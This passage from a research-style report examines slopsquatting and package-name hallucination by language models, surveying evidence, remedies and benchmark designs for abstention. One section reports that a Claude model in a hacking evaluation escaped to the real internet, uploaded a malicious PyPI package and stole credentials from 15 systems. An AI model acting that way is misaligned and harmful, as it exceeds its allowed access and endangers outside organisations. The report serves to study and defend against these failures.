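To confirm a slopsquatting attack with a victim, an investigator would have to show that a model invented the package name, that an attacker published malware under it, and that someone installed the package because of the model. No case in the table meets all three conditions.

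| Case | Did a model invent the name? | Malicious package? | Did outsiders install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm name in Churilov's test | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| unused-imports on npm | Unproven | Yes | Downloads, for unknown reasons |
| Softjourn engineer | Yes, by a second-hand account | Yes, by the same account | No, the engineer stopped |
| huggingface-cli | Yes | No | Yes |
| react-codeshift | Very probably | No | Probably, in small numbers |
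| Pandex's test packages | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Exploited llms.txt reference | Unknown | Yes, by news reports | Unknown |
| Upload by Claude Mythos 5 | No | Yes | Yes, on 15 systems |

The closest case is the npm name in Churilov's test, which a model gave in April 2026, when no such package existed. Malware later appeared under that name, but the attacker could have arrived at it independently, and Churilov could not see whether anyone installed the package.

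The evidence about the name is weaker for unused-imports. The name is short for eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a real tool that finds unneeded lines in JavaScript code, and npm has since taken control of the short name. Durnas reports that the malicious package was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. Either a model or a person in a hurry might well drop the prefix, and some of the downloads may come from old projects that still list the package. Durnas concedes that Aikido cannot prove what the attackers intended.

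Churchill (2026) reports a near miss at the software firm Softjourn in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*. A coding agent recommended a package whose name it had invented and that an attacker had already registered. The firm requires a manual check of every package an AI recommends, and the engineer didn't install this one after finding that the project's repository was only days old and had almost no downloads. Churchill's newsletter is not a first-hand report and doesn't name the package, so outsiders can't look up the malware or test whether a model suggests the name. The incident is worth following up but is not yet documented.

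In the only case with confirmed compromises, the attacker was a language model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of three organizations. In one test, the model found a document instructing developers to install a Python package that was not on PyPI, as the security company Sophos recounts. The model created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, according to Willison (2026), and stole credentials from a security company that routinely installs packages to scan them.

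Hakan (2026) compared Anthropic's account with public registry data in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter. The data show that the package had 19 downloads through pip on July 18, while the popular package whose name it imitated had 778,243. PyPI quarantined the imitation within 18 minutes, sooner than the hour Willison gives for its removal. Anthropic later identified the model as Claude Mythos 5 and attributed its conduct to recklessness and a tendency to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet.

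Real machines ran malware in this case, but it was not slopsquatting, because the package name came from a test document. It is closer to dependency confusion, in which someone publishes a package on a public registry under a name that a company uses only internally. The case still helps show how far an unknown package can spread before a registry reacts. The package reached 15 systems in under an hour, though at least one belonged to a company that deliberately installs suspicious packages.

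### Whether low rates are enough

One reading of this record is that even low rates are dangerous, because attackers need so little. Registering a name is free, and Churilov puts the cost of all the model queries in the study at about $1,160. On average, each name that all five models invented came up about once in every 7,700 responses. If programmers sent models a million similar requests a day, a given name of this kind would come up about 130 times. Real requests differ from the test prompts and many users would not install the package, but stealing one company's credentials may be enough to make the attack worthwhile. The demonstrations by Lanyado and Pandex support this reading, since both found that people or agents install such packages soon after they appear.

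The second reading is that the attack is possible but unattractive. Lanyado's demonstration is almost three years old, and the word "slopsquatting" has been in use since at least April 2025, yet the public record still has no well-documented victim. Security companies have a commercial interest in finding one and malware databases to search, so it is some evidence for this reading that Aikido's best example is a package whose purpose it can't prove. Attackers can also register misspellings of popular packages instead. After its first day, the react-codeshift package drew one to four downloads a day, while a misspelling of a package with hundreds of thousands of daily downloads needs only a tiny share of them to do better.

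The lack of victims is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Someone who discovers malware on a computer can usually find out which package it came from, but may no longer know whether the name came from a chatbot, a tutorial or memory. Databases of malicious packages don't record how each victim came across the package. Because invented names often resemble real ones, investigators could also have classified some slopsquatting attacks as typosquatting. The demonstrations leave little doubt that an attack would work, so the disagreement is about how often anyone tries.

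The easiest way to learn more would be to inspect the 22 packages that Churilov did not open. If several contain malware, attackers are already using names that models invent, whatever their reason for choosing them. If they are ordinary projects, the 1% registration rate mostly reflects programmers who happened to choose the same names as the models.

A better experiment would compare names that models invent with equally plausible names that no model suggests, leaving out any that the registries block. If attackers choose names that models suggest, they should register the invented names more often and put malware in more of them. The study would need about 2,300 names in each group, as many as Churilov found in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the registration rate from 1% to 2%.

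Companies that run coding agents could provide the most direct evidence, if their logs record both the package name a model produced and the command that installed it. They could match those logs against databases of malicious packages to count the users who received malware this way, and could separate names the model made up from names it read in a skill or an llms.txt file. A count near zero across millions of installations would favour the second reading, while a few dozen confirmed cases would be enough to reject it.

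## Tests of ways to prevent wrong identifiers

The usual advice for avoiding invented package names is to look up each name in the registry before installing it. This check misses substitutions and names that attackers have already registered, so researchers have tried several stronger remedies. They have tested nearly all of them on packages, where a complete public list makes the answers easy to grade. Most of the tests count only invented names, so a remedy can score perfectly and still leave users with the wrong package.

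### The limit of the existence check

The Python package tabula-py extracts tables from PDF files, but programs import it as tabula, so a model can easily tell a user to run "pip install tabula". Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up tabula on September 2, 2026, and found an unrelated package by a different author that formats plain-text tables. The installation would succeed, so the user would notice the error only when the program failed. Schipper found similar results for three other names.

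| Name | What PyPI has under that name | What the user probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| tabula | A formatter for plain-text tables, last release in 2012 | tabula-py |
| haystack | A tool for searching a program's memory, last release in 2017 | haystack-ai, for building applications on language models |
| faiss | A single release from 2019 | faiss-cpu |
| pil | A long-dormant package | pillow |

Schipper took all four names from *Names Can Hurt*, which tested a detector on code from two Llama models. The detector looks up each name on PyPI and then judges any package it finds by its public record. It flagged 179 mentions of packages, 90 of which named packages that exist on PyPI. The paper concludes that about half of the models' hallucinations were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, which an existence check would have let through.

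That share is probably too high, because the detector collected names from import statements as well as install commands, and "import tabula" is correct code. The other three names in the table are also correct in an import statement, as are camelot and skimage. These six names account for 54 of the 90 flags, and pil alone accounts for 36. The detector had a list of import names that differ from package names, but it used the list only when PyPI had no package with the import name, as a precaution against attackers who register such names. The authors did not inspect every flagged package, so some may be small but legitimate projects. The paper therefore provides good examples of wrong names that pass an existence check, but no reliable rate.

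An existence check can also raise false alarms. Schipper extracted 34 package names from a month of install commands that his programming agents had proposed. The only name missing from the registries was a tool he had written and never published. An early version of his script also mistook the words "both" and "installation" for package names, and the registries contained packages with those names. When so many names are taken, a package's existence is weak evidence that it is the right one.

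### Restricting the model to registered names

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, built the existence check into the process of writing, so that the model cannot produce an unregistered name in an install command. The method has four steps:

1. The software compiles PyPI's list, which had 706,618 names at the time, into a map of every sequence of characters that can lead to a registered name. This takes about 4.4 seconds, but the software saves the map and can reload it in under a tenth of a second.
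2. A parser follows the model's output. It leaves prose and ordinary code alone and intervenes only after "pip install" in a block of code.
3. Before the model picks each token of the name, the software works out which tokens can still lead to a registered name and rules out all the others.
4. The model can end the name only if the characters so far form a complete registered name.

In terms of the temperature formula given earlier, if *A* is the set of permitted tokens, a token *i* in *A* has probability

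*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j* in *A*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

and every other token has probability zero.

The researchers tested PackMonitor on five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. It reduced the share of nonexistent packages among those the models named from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero, and responses took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long. Its design rules out nonexistent packages, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The test covered only "pip install" commands in chat answers, not lists of requirements or the work of programming agents. PackMonitor also needs access to the model's token scores, which a customer of a commercial chatbot usually doesn't have.

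#### Whether a forced name is the right name

Ruling out invented names can sometimes make a model give a real but wrong name instead. Suppose a model has written the first part of a package name. It gives a probability of 70% to a continuation that leads to no registered package, 20% to one that leads to an unrelated package and 10% to one that leads to the right package. If software rules out the first continuation, the probability of the unrelated package rises to 67% and that of the right one to 33%. A failed installation would have revealed the invented name, but a user who gets the unrelated package doesn't see that error.

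The restriction should sometimes help. Claude Haiku 4.5's invented name @opentelemetry/auto is the beginning of a real one, so a version of PackMonitor for npm install commands would have stopped the model from ending the name there and might have led it to the right package. But when a model writes "pip install tabula", PackMonitor changes nothing, because tabula is on the list.

The paper did not test whether the names were the right ones. It reports that HumanEval scores stayed the same, but HumanEval's programming problems ask for short functions, not install commands, so PackMonitor rarely needed to intervene.

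The number of packages each model named is weak evidence of whether it replaced its invented packages with real ones. For four of the five models, the total with PackMonitor was close to the number of real packages named without it, which is consistent with mostly dropping the inventions without replacing them. CodeLlama, however, went from 941 real packages to 1,514, and some of the additional ones could be substitutions. One possible cause is that PackMonitor accepts only package names until the end of the line, so a stray word of prose could become a package such as "both". The comparison is rough because another model wrote new requests during each test run.

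### Retrieval and self-checking

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tested three other remedies on two small open models. For retrieval, they built a database of questions that the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help answer, and added the five most relevant entries to each prompt. For self-checking, they asked the model whether each package it had named was valid. If the output was no, they had the model answer again without that package, up to five times. For the third remedy, they fine-tuned both models on the answers from the main experiment, after removing the invented names.

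The table shows the share of invented packages. The response times come from the PackMonitor paper, which measured them on a different set of requests. Where a cell gives two times, the first is for DeepSeek Coder.

| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | Response time compared with no remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% | 1 |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% | 1.25 and 1.61 |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% | 1.94 and 1.39 |
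| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% | Not measured |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% | Not measured |
| PackMonitor | 0% | 0% | 1.13 and 1.24 |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, which classifies most names as valid, including those it has invented. Fine-tuning worked best of the three but made the models worse at programming. The share of HumanEval problems that DeepSeek Coder solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. When Liu and colleagues retested the fine-tuned models for the PackMonitor paper, DeepSeek Coder's share fell from 72.6% to 45.7% and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%.

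#### The comparison of August 2026

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared seven remedies that leave the model unchanged. They were retrieval, self-checking and five ways of choosing tokens, including a temperature of zero. The study tested them on eight open models with one to eight billion parameters, using 1,000 requests for package recommendations in each of four programming languages. The average shares of invented packages were as follows.

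| Language | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-checking | Temperature of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22% | 11% | 19% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 23% | 36% | 18% | 18% |
| Ruby | 35% | 12% | 32% | 30% |
| Rust | 38% | 13% | 33% | 35% |

Retrieval gave the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but it raised the rate for seven of the eight models in JavaScript. The authors suspect that the npm search index or their search setup caused the increase. A company that uses retrieval should therefore test it on each registry. The requests may also have suited retrieval unusually well, because a model wrote them from the descriptions of popular packages. A method that chooses tokens by comparing the model's early and late layers raised the average rate from 29.7% to 38.0%.

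The authors also tried prompts that told the model to use a nonexistent package. Without a remedy, 47% to 93% of the packages the models then named did not exist. Either retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate of nonexistent packages in 29 of the 32 combinations. For Gemma 4B in Python, retrieval reduced the rate from 77% to 11%. The other methods only change how the model picks tokens, and a false name in the prompt makes the tokens of that name very likely.

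This study also came closest to testing whether the names were right. Each request was based on a known package's description, and on average the models included that package in their answers to only 23% of the requests. The other answers were not necessarily wrong, since several packages can often do the same job. The authors also scored whether the recommended packages had similar descriptions to the original. Of the remedies they judged on both validity and usefulness, setting the temperature to zero balanced the two best, though it reduced the average rate of invented names only from 29.7% to 25.6%.

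Passing the request to another model may not help much. In *Names Can Hurt*, the detector sent the larger Llama 3.3 70B 85 requests that Llama 3.1 8B had failed, and the larger model produced code without a flagged name in only 14 cases. The paper attributes this to errors that the two models share and recommends a second model from a different family. False alarms could also explain some of the failures, because any competent model would repeat a correct import, such as PIL, that the detector had wrongly flagged.

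### Training the model not to invent names

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) looked for a form of training that does less damage to programming ability. Its method, adaptive unlearning, gives the model requests that tend to produce invented package names and checks every package in the answers against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the registered names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before. When a request no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues.

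The share of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on programming tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. But the researchers trained the models on only 20 requests, chosen because they had produced many invented packages, and tested them on two rewordings of each. The improvement held when requests were reworded, but this test did not establish whether it extends to new tasks.

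If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method treats that name as valid. Training then makes the model more likely to give it, and nothing in the process reveals the mistake. The researchers therefore recommend checking the copy of the registry for such names before training.

The same problem can arise without an attacker, because tabula would also count as valid. In the paper's own example, training shifted probability for a request about a web framework from two invented names to uvicorn and wsgiref. Uvicorn is a suitable web server, but wsgiref comes with Python and needs no installation.

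A smaller change to the model had more limited effects. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) located the parts of three open models that most influenced the choice between real and invented names, and trained an addition of about 731 kilobytes to those parts. When the models recommended packages, the rate of invented names fell by 79.9% on the requests used for the editing and by 65.4% on new ones. The rate fell by 34.0% when they recommended install commands and by only 12.8% when they wrote code, so a large improvement on one kind of request may not carry over to another.

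### Judging a package by its record

Spracklen told Communications of the ACM that retrieval from the full registry has the same weakness as unlearning, because an attacker's package is in the registry too. He suggests combining retrieval with fine-tuning and a curated list of known good packages. A curated list would exclude most new malware, but someone has to maintain it. If it contains only popular packages, it could also make canonical substitution more common, because a model would have to replace a rare but correct package with a famous one.

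A registry also shows when a package first appeared, how many releases it has had, who published it and where its source code is. The second stage of the detector in *Names Can Hurt* combines this record with features of the name, such as its length. It uses ten features in 400 decision trees, but a simple rule that treats a package as suspicious if its record lists neither a maintainer nor a GitHub address did just as well. Both results rest on only 2 to 12 invented names per model. New legitimate packages may also lack these details, and *Names Can Hurt* does not test whether an attacker could get past the detector by filling them in.

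*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* gives each warning a level of confidence, so that a company can block some packages and send others to a person for review. Each warning rule starts with two numbers, α and β, and its confidence is

(α + *s*) / (α + β + *s* + *f*),

where *s* is the number of warnings that reviewers have confirmed and *f* the number they have dismissed. For a package less than 180 days old with no named author, α is 3 and β is 7, so the confidence starts at 0.30. If reviewers dismiss 20 such warnings and confirm none, it falls to 0.10. The starting values for this rule are the authors' judgement, not measurements.

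The authors tested the detector on 1,734 programs from six models. The rules about a package's record added ten warnings, each with a confidence of about 0.30, and all were caused by two registered packages that the prompts had mentioned by name. The authors do not claim that either package is malicious, only that such a check can detect something an existence check misses. After allowing for import names that differ from package names, they found no invented imports for the detector to find in the 1,134 programs written for realistic tasks, because those tasks mostly call for well-known libraries.

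These rules look for packages that someone registered recently, perhaps after seeing a model invent the name. They would not catch tabula, haystack or faiss, which are all more than seven years old. *Importing Phantoms* proposes accepting only packages that existed before the model's training data ended. That would exclude names that attackers registered later, but it would still accept tabula and would reject a legitimate new package that an agent had found by searching.

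### Comparing the result with the request

An identity check would catch the wrong package, tabula, because its PyPI description mentions plain-text tables, while the user asked for PDFs. The table gives a short procedure for three kinds of identifier, with the evidence for each step.

| Step | Package | Citation | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Note what the user wants | The task and the project | The title, first author, year and claim | The subject and the owner or creator | Advised only |
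| 2. Look up the identifier | Registry page | DOI and title search | Web address | Tested, mostly for packages |
| 3. Compare the subject | Description | Title | Page or video title | Used to grade models, not tested as a safeguard |
| 4. Compare the source | Publisher, age and source repository | First author, year and journal | Owner of the site or channel | Small tests of package records; otherwise advised |
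| 5. Confirm independently | Install command in the project's own repository | The passage that supports the claim | A link from the owner's main site | Advised only |

The person or model making the comparison should use the registry's record rather than a model's memory, because models were especially poor at recalling what a database code stands for.

Step 5 matters for packages because publishers write their own descriptions on PyPI and supply the link to the source code, so an imitation can copy both from the real project. It is safer to start from the project's repository and follow its instructions to the package. Those instructions can also be wrong, as the unclaimed names in companies' llms.txt files showed, so the earlier steps are still necessary. In the tests of programming agents, searching for the repository first greatly reduced wrong GitHub addresses.

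If a citation's DOI and title lead to different works, the author and year help show which one the writer meant. Software can do most of this checking, and *LLM Ghostbusters* lists bibliographic databases among the sources that could support automatic validity checks. Step 5 still requires someone to read the paper.

If the uploader has renamed a linked video, the channel can still show whether the link is right. Checking who owns the page is even more important for login pages, since an imitation will have the right title and appearance. In Lindy's case, step 3 alone would have blocked the link, because the title "Never Gonna Give You Up" does not describe a tutorial.

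## How to test whether a model declines or checks when it should

Most tests of preventive measures count invented names, so a model gets no credit for admitting that it does not know a package. To measure whether a model admits this, a test needs questions about identifiers the model is unlikely to know and a rule under which abstaining can score higher than guessing. Several published benchmarks have such a rule, but few of their questions are about identifiers.

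### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly averages 0.1 points per guess and nothing for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may score an admission of ignorance lower than an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to compare versions of a model, which favours the versions that guess.

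Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors instead. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t* and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) An error costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

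Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 |
| B | 52 | 3 | 45 | 52% | 52 − 3 × 3 = 43 |

Model A is more accurate than Model B, but a model that never answered would outscore it at this threshold. The penalty for an error only has to exceed about 0.22 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 18%, for Model B to outscore Model A.

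Real models show the same reversal. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time, wrong 20.8%, and abstained on the rest. The older model had the higher accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

### Choosing the penalty

The right penalty for an error depends on how the model is used. A researcher who asks for ten papers to browse can discard a false reference in a minute, so a threshold of 0.5 may be reasonable. An agent that installs packages unattended could run malware, so a threshold of 0.99, which deducts 99 points for an error, might suit it better.

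Kalai and colleagues accept this and consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm. They suggest stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution and, in principle, perform best at every threshold. But they acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask for something. Measuring how cautious a model is by default, rather than whether it can adjust, therefore requires a test with no stated penalty.

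In February 2026 they tried both on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1, stating the penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for the other two. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even when the prompt stated the penalty, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

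The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This raised every model's score when the prompt stated the penalty. The method would probably catch few cases of canonical substitution, because a model that gives a famous identifier in place of the right one is likely to give the same one both times.

### What existing benchmarks show

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some resemble the situations in which models give wrong identifiers, including questions that rest on a false premise (like the request for Lindy's nonexistent tutorial), ask about events after the model's training, or leave the user's intention unclear.

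When they should have abstained, the models did so on nearly all questions in some datasets and almost none in others. Larger Llama models were hardly better at this than smaller ones. Further training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the resulting models often made up the missing information even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. These models are at least a year old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

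#### Invented names

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from 2024 on things that do not exist. The researchers made some names by mixing words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked the results against the databases the words came from. They used language models to generate other names, for businesses, events and products, and discarded any that a web search found. They then asked each model to describe the things named and counted how often it treated them as real.

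This false acceptance rate, averaged over the two sets, ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names but only 19% of the others, and four more models also accepted the mixed names more often. Models may be more likely to accept a name built from familiar parts, which would matter for invented package names that blend two real ones. But the two sets also covered different subjects, so the parts of the name may not be the cause.

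Llama's caution had a price. On 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia, the same model declined 57% of the time and GPT-4o 4%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 43.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% |

By the threshold rule, GPT-4o does better than Llama at thresholds below about 0.4, and Llama does better at higher ones. Bang and colleagues classify all of these refusals as false because the Wikipedia pages were presumably in the models' training data. That is too strict, since a model may not retain a fact from its training data, and declining is the right response when it hasn't.

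#### The latest scores

The most current results come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the company's test, which had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt told models to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 0.5. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

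Scores have risen quickly since then. On the original questions, the highest accuracy rose from 39% in November 2025 to 57% in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first. By September, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience* results page, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and GPT-6 Astra had the best net score, at 44. The company then removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the new version, lists net scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

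These net scores are close, but the models behave very differently. The published figures imply roughly the following shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the list, but at a threshold of 0.75 it would do barely better than a model that never answered.

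Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it did not get right. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original version, at 1%. A model that small knows relatively little, so it presumably declined almost every question. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. Refusals had a similar effect in the package tests, where they changed GPT-5.4-mini's rank.

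Artificial Analysis (2026) also counts the hallucination rate in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a widely used general ranking. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5%. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream rankings to stop penalizing abstention, and this is a small step in that direction. A model that never answered would still get full marks for the 5% and none for the 10%.

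### Why general questions are not enough

General question sets rarely contain identifiers. Jackson and colleagues avoided questions about publishing details and page numbers, except in fields such as law, where knowing a particular provision is part of the subject. The answers are mostly dates, names, numbers and places, so a model could do well on the set and still guess identifiers. The set also tests little recent knowledge, because fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned information that first appeared in 2025.

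A few published tests come closer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Med-HALT, a medical benchmark with two identifier tasks. In one, the model has to give the link to a paper from its abstract, and in the other, the title of a paper from its number in PubMed, the index of biomedical papers.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, wrote 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. A language model continued each conversation with follow-up questions. For law, research and medicine, the researchers judged separately whether each cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. For programming, they looked for packages and functions that do not exist. About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed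 without web search and about 30% with it.

This is the closest published equivalent to an identifier test, since citing a real work that does not support the claim is a substitution. But the instructions required citations, so some errors were forced guesses. The headline rate covers only the claims a model made, so it does not show how often the model abstained or should have. It also does not show whether the wrong references were famous.

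### A proposed identifier test

The design below is a proposal, not a published benchmark. Most of its parts have precedents, but none of the tests described so far combines them. The proposed design uses six kinds of target.

| Target | Example | Good response without tools | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | The package name of NumPy | Gives it | Easier Wikipedia questions from Bang and colleagues |
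| Rare | The code of an obscure Gene Ontology term | Abstains unless it has retained the code | Little-cited papers from Fan and colleagues |
| Nonexistent | A tutorial that a company never made | Says that it knows of none | Invented names from Bang and colleagues |
| Ambiguous | The repository called Kronos | Asks which one | Unclear requests from Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Recent | A repository created last month | Abstains | Recent repositories from Spira and colleagues |
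| Famous control | The video of "Never Gonna Give You Up" | Gives the famous link | Old repositories from Spira and colleagues |

The controls detect crude fixes, such as Lindy's instruction not to Rickroll people. A model that followed this instruction might do well on the other requests for videos but refuse a fan who wants the song.

Before running any model, testers should write down two predictions for each rare or recent target. One is the most famous identifier of that kind, such as the most starred repository on GitHub. The other is the identifier of the most famous thing with a similar name, such as ohmyzsh/ohmyzsh for a project whose name begins with "oh my". If models mostly give the second identifier, overshadowing explains the errors better than general popularity does.

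Testing more targets is more informative than repeating runs on the same few. A hundred runs on each of 15 repositories measure those 15 precisely but reveal little about other repositories. With 400 independent targets in a group, the margin of error on a rate is at most about five percentage points. Results for opaque and guessable identifiers should be reported separately, because a model can guess a likely package name but not a YouTube video ID.

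Publishing nonexistent package names would give attackers a list of names to register. Testers can avoid this by drawing most nonexistent targets from catalogues that outsiders cannot add to, such as the Gene Ontology, and by keeping the package questions private. They can still publish a sample. Artificial Analysis found that 86 models' net scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so publishing some questions need not distort the results.

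Each question should run under five conditions:

1. The model has no tools and must give an identifier. This shows what it can recall.
2. It has no tools and receives an ordinary request.
3. It has no tools, and the prompt states the penalty for an error.
4. It can search the registry and receives an ordinary request.
5. It can search, but the search returns nothing or only a similar name.

The last condition matters because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search fails, as Kalai and colleagues note. The testers should also vary the wording, since small changes made Cursor CLI go from searching in every run to searching in none.

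### Grading the answers

Software can do most of the grading. It extracts the identifier, checks that it exists and compares its registry entry with the target. It then classifies the final answer as correct, a substitution, an invention, a placeholder or an abstention. It records lookups separately, because a model can look something up and still give the wrong answer. The record of lookups should come from the tool's log, since a model can claim to have checked a registry when it has not.

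Exact identifiers are easier to grade than ordinary facts, which usually need a language model as judge. The judge in AbstentionBench was correct on about 88% of a sample of responses. The judge in HalluHard agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a reference was correct, but on only 88% about whether it supported the claim. An identifier test needs a judge mainly to recognize abstentions and requests for clarification.

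The test needs a fixed rule for grading hedged answers. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response that expresses uncertainty or gives caveats as an abstention. But when the question asks for an identifier, "I think it is GO:0001822, but please check" should count as an answer, because the user now has a code to copy. The grader can record the warning separately.

The next step is to count how often each wrong identifier and the right one appear in public text, to see whether the substitutions are canonical. Testers can then use the over-representation ratio from the database experiments to compare the wrong answers with a baseline, preferably the identifiers that the model is known to be able to produce. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 substitutions are very common codes. The model may have no special preference for these codes if they also make up 40% of everything it produces, but it does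 have one if they make up only 10%.

### Abstention precision and recall

Kirichenko and colleagues measure abstention by recall and precision. Recall is the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. Each question in their datasets has a fixed label for whether the model should abstain. Fixed labels work for questions about things that don't exist, but whether a model should decline to give a rare code depends on what the model has retained.

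The first condition of the proposed test solves this by requiring the model to answer. If the model then gives the wrong identifier, it should have abstained. Suppose a model gets the following results on 200 questions.

| Response to the ordinary request | Wrong when forced to answer | Right when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66 | 14 |
| Answered | 44 | 76 |

Recall is 66 out of 110, or 60%, and precision is 66 out of 80, or about 83%. The 14 needless abstentions are 16% of the 90 questions the model could have answered. A model that always abstained would have 100% recall but only 55% precision, so a report should give both numbers.

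The SimpleQA results give a rough estimate of how often a real model abstains when it should. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only right answers would earn credit, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its rate of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its rate of wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, about 91% of the abstentions it gave up had been appropriate, because it got those questions wrong when it guessed. On the same assumption, it had originally abstained on about 73% of all the questions it got wrong when it guessed.

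### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows how a model would perform at every level of caution, whereas precision and recall describe it at only one. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, the tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the risk at each possible cut-off.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its fifth, seventh, ninth and tenth most confident answers are wrong.

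| Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong | Risk | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| Top 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 2 |
| Top 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 0 |
| All 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% | −6 |

With an error costing 3 points, the model does best if it answers only the four questions it is most confident about.

Canonical substitution could add errors to the most useful part of this curve. Wang and colleagues found that models can be confident in a wrong answer that rests on a common association. If the same is true of famous identifiers, some of the errors will be among the most confident answers, and a stricter cut-off will not remove them. Plotting the canonical substitutions separately would show whether this happens.

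The tester can take the model's confidence from its token probabilities or ask for a percentage. The tester can also state several confidence thresholds in turn and observe which questions the model still answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest the same method for checking whether a model's behaviour follows the stated threshold. As they point out, a calibration score alone is not enough, because a model that was always wrong and reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

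### Verification rate

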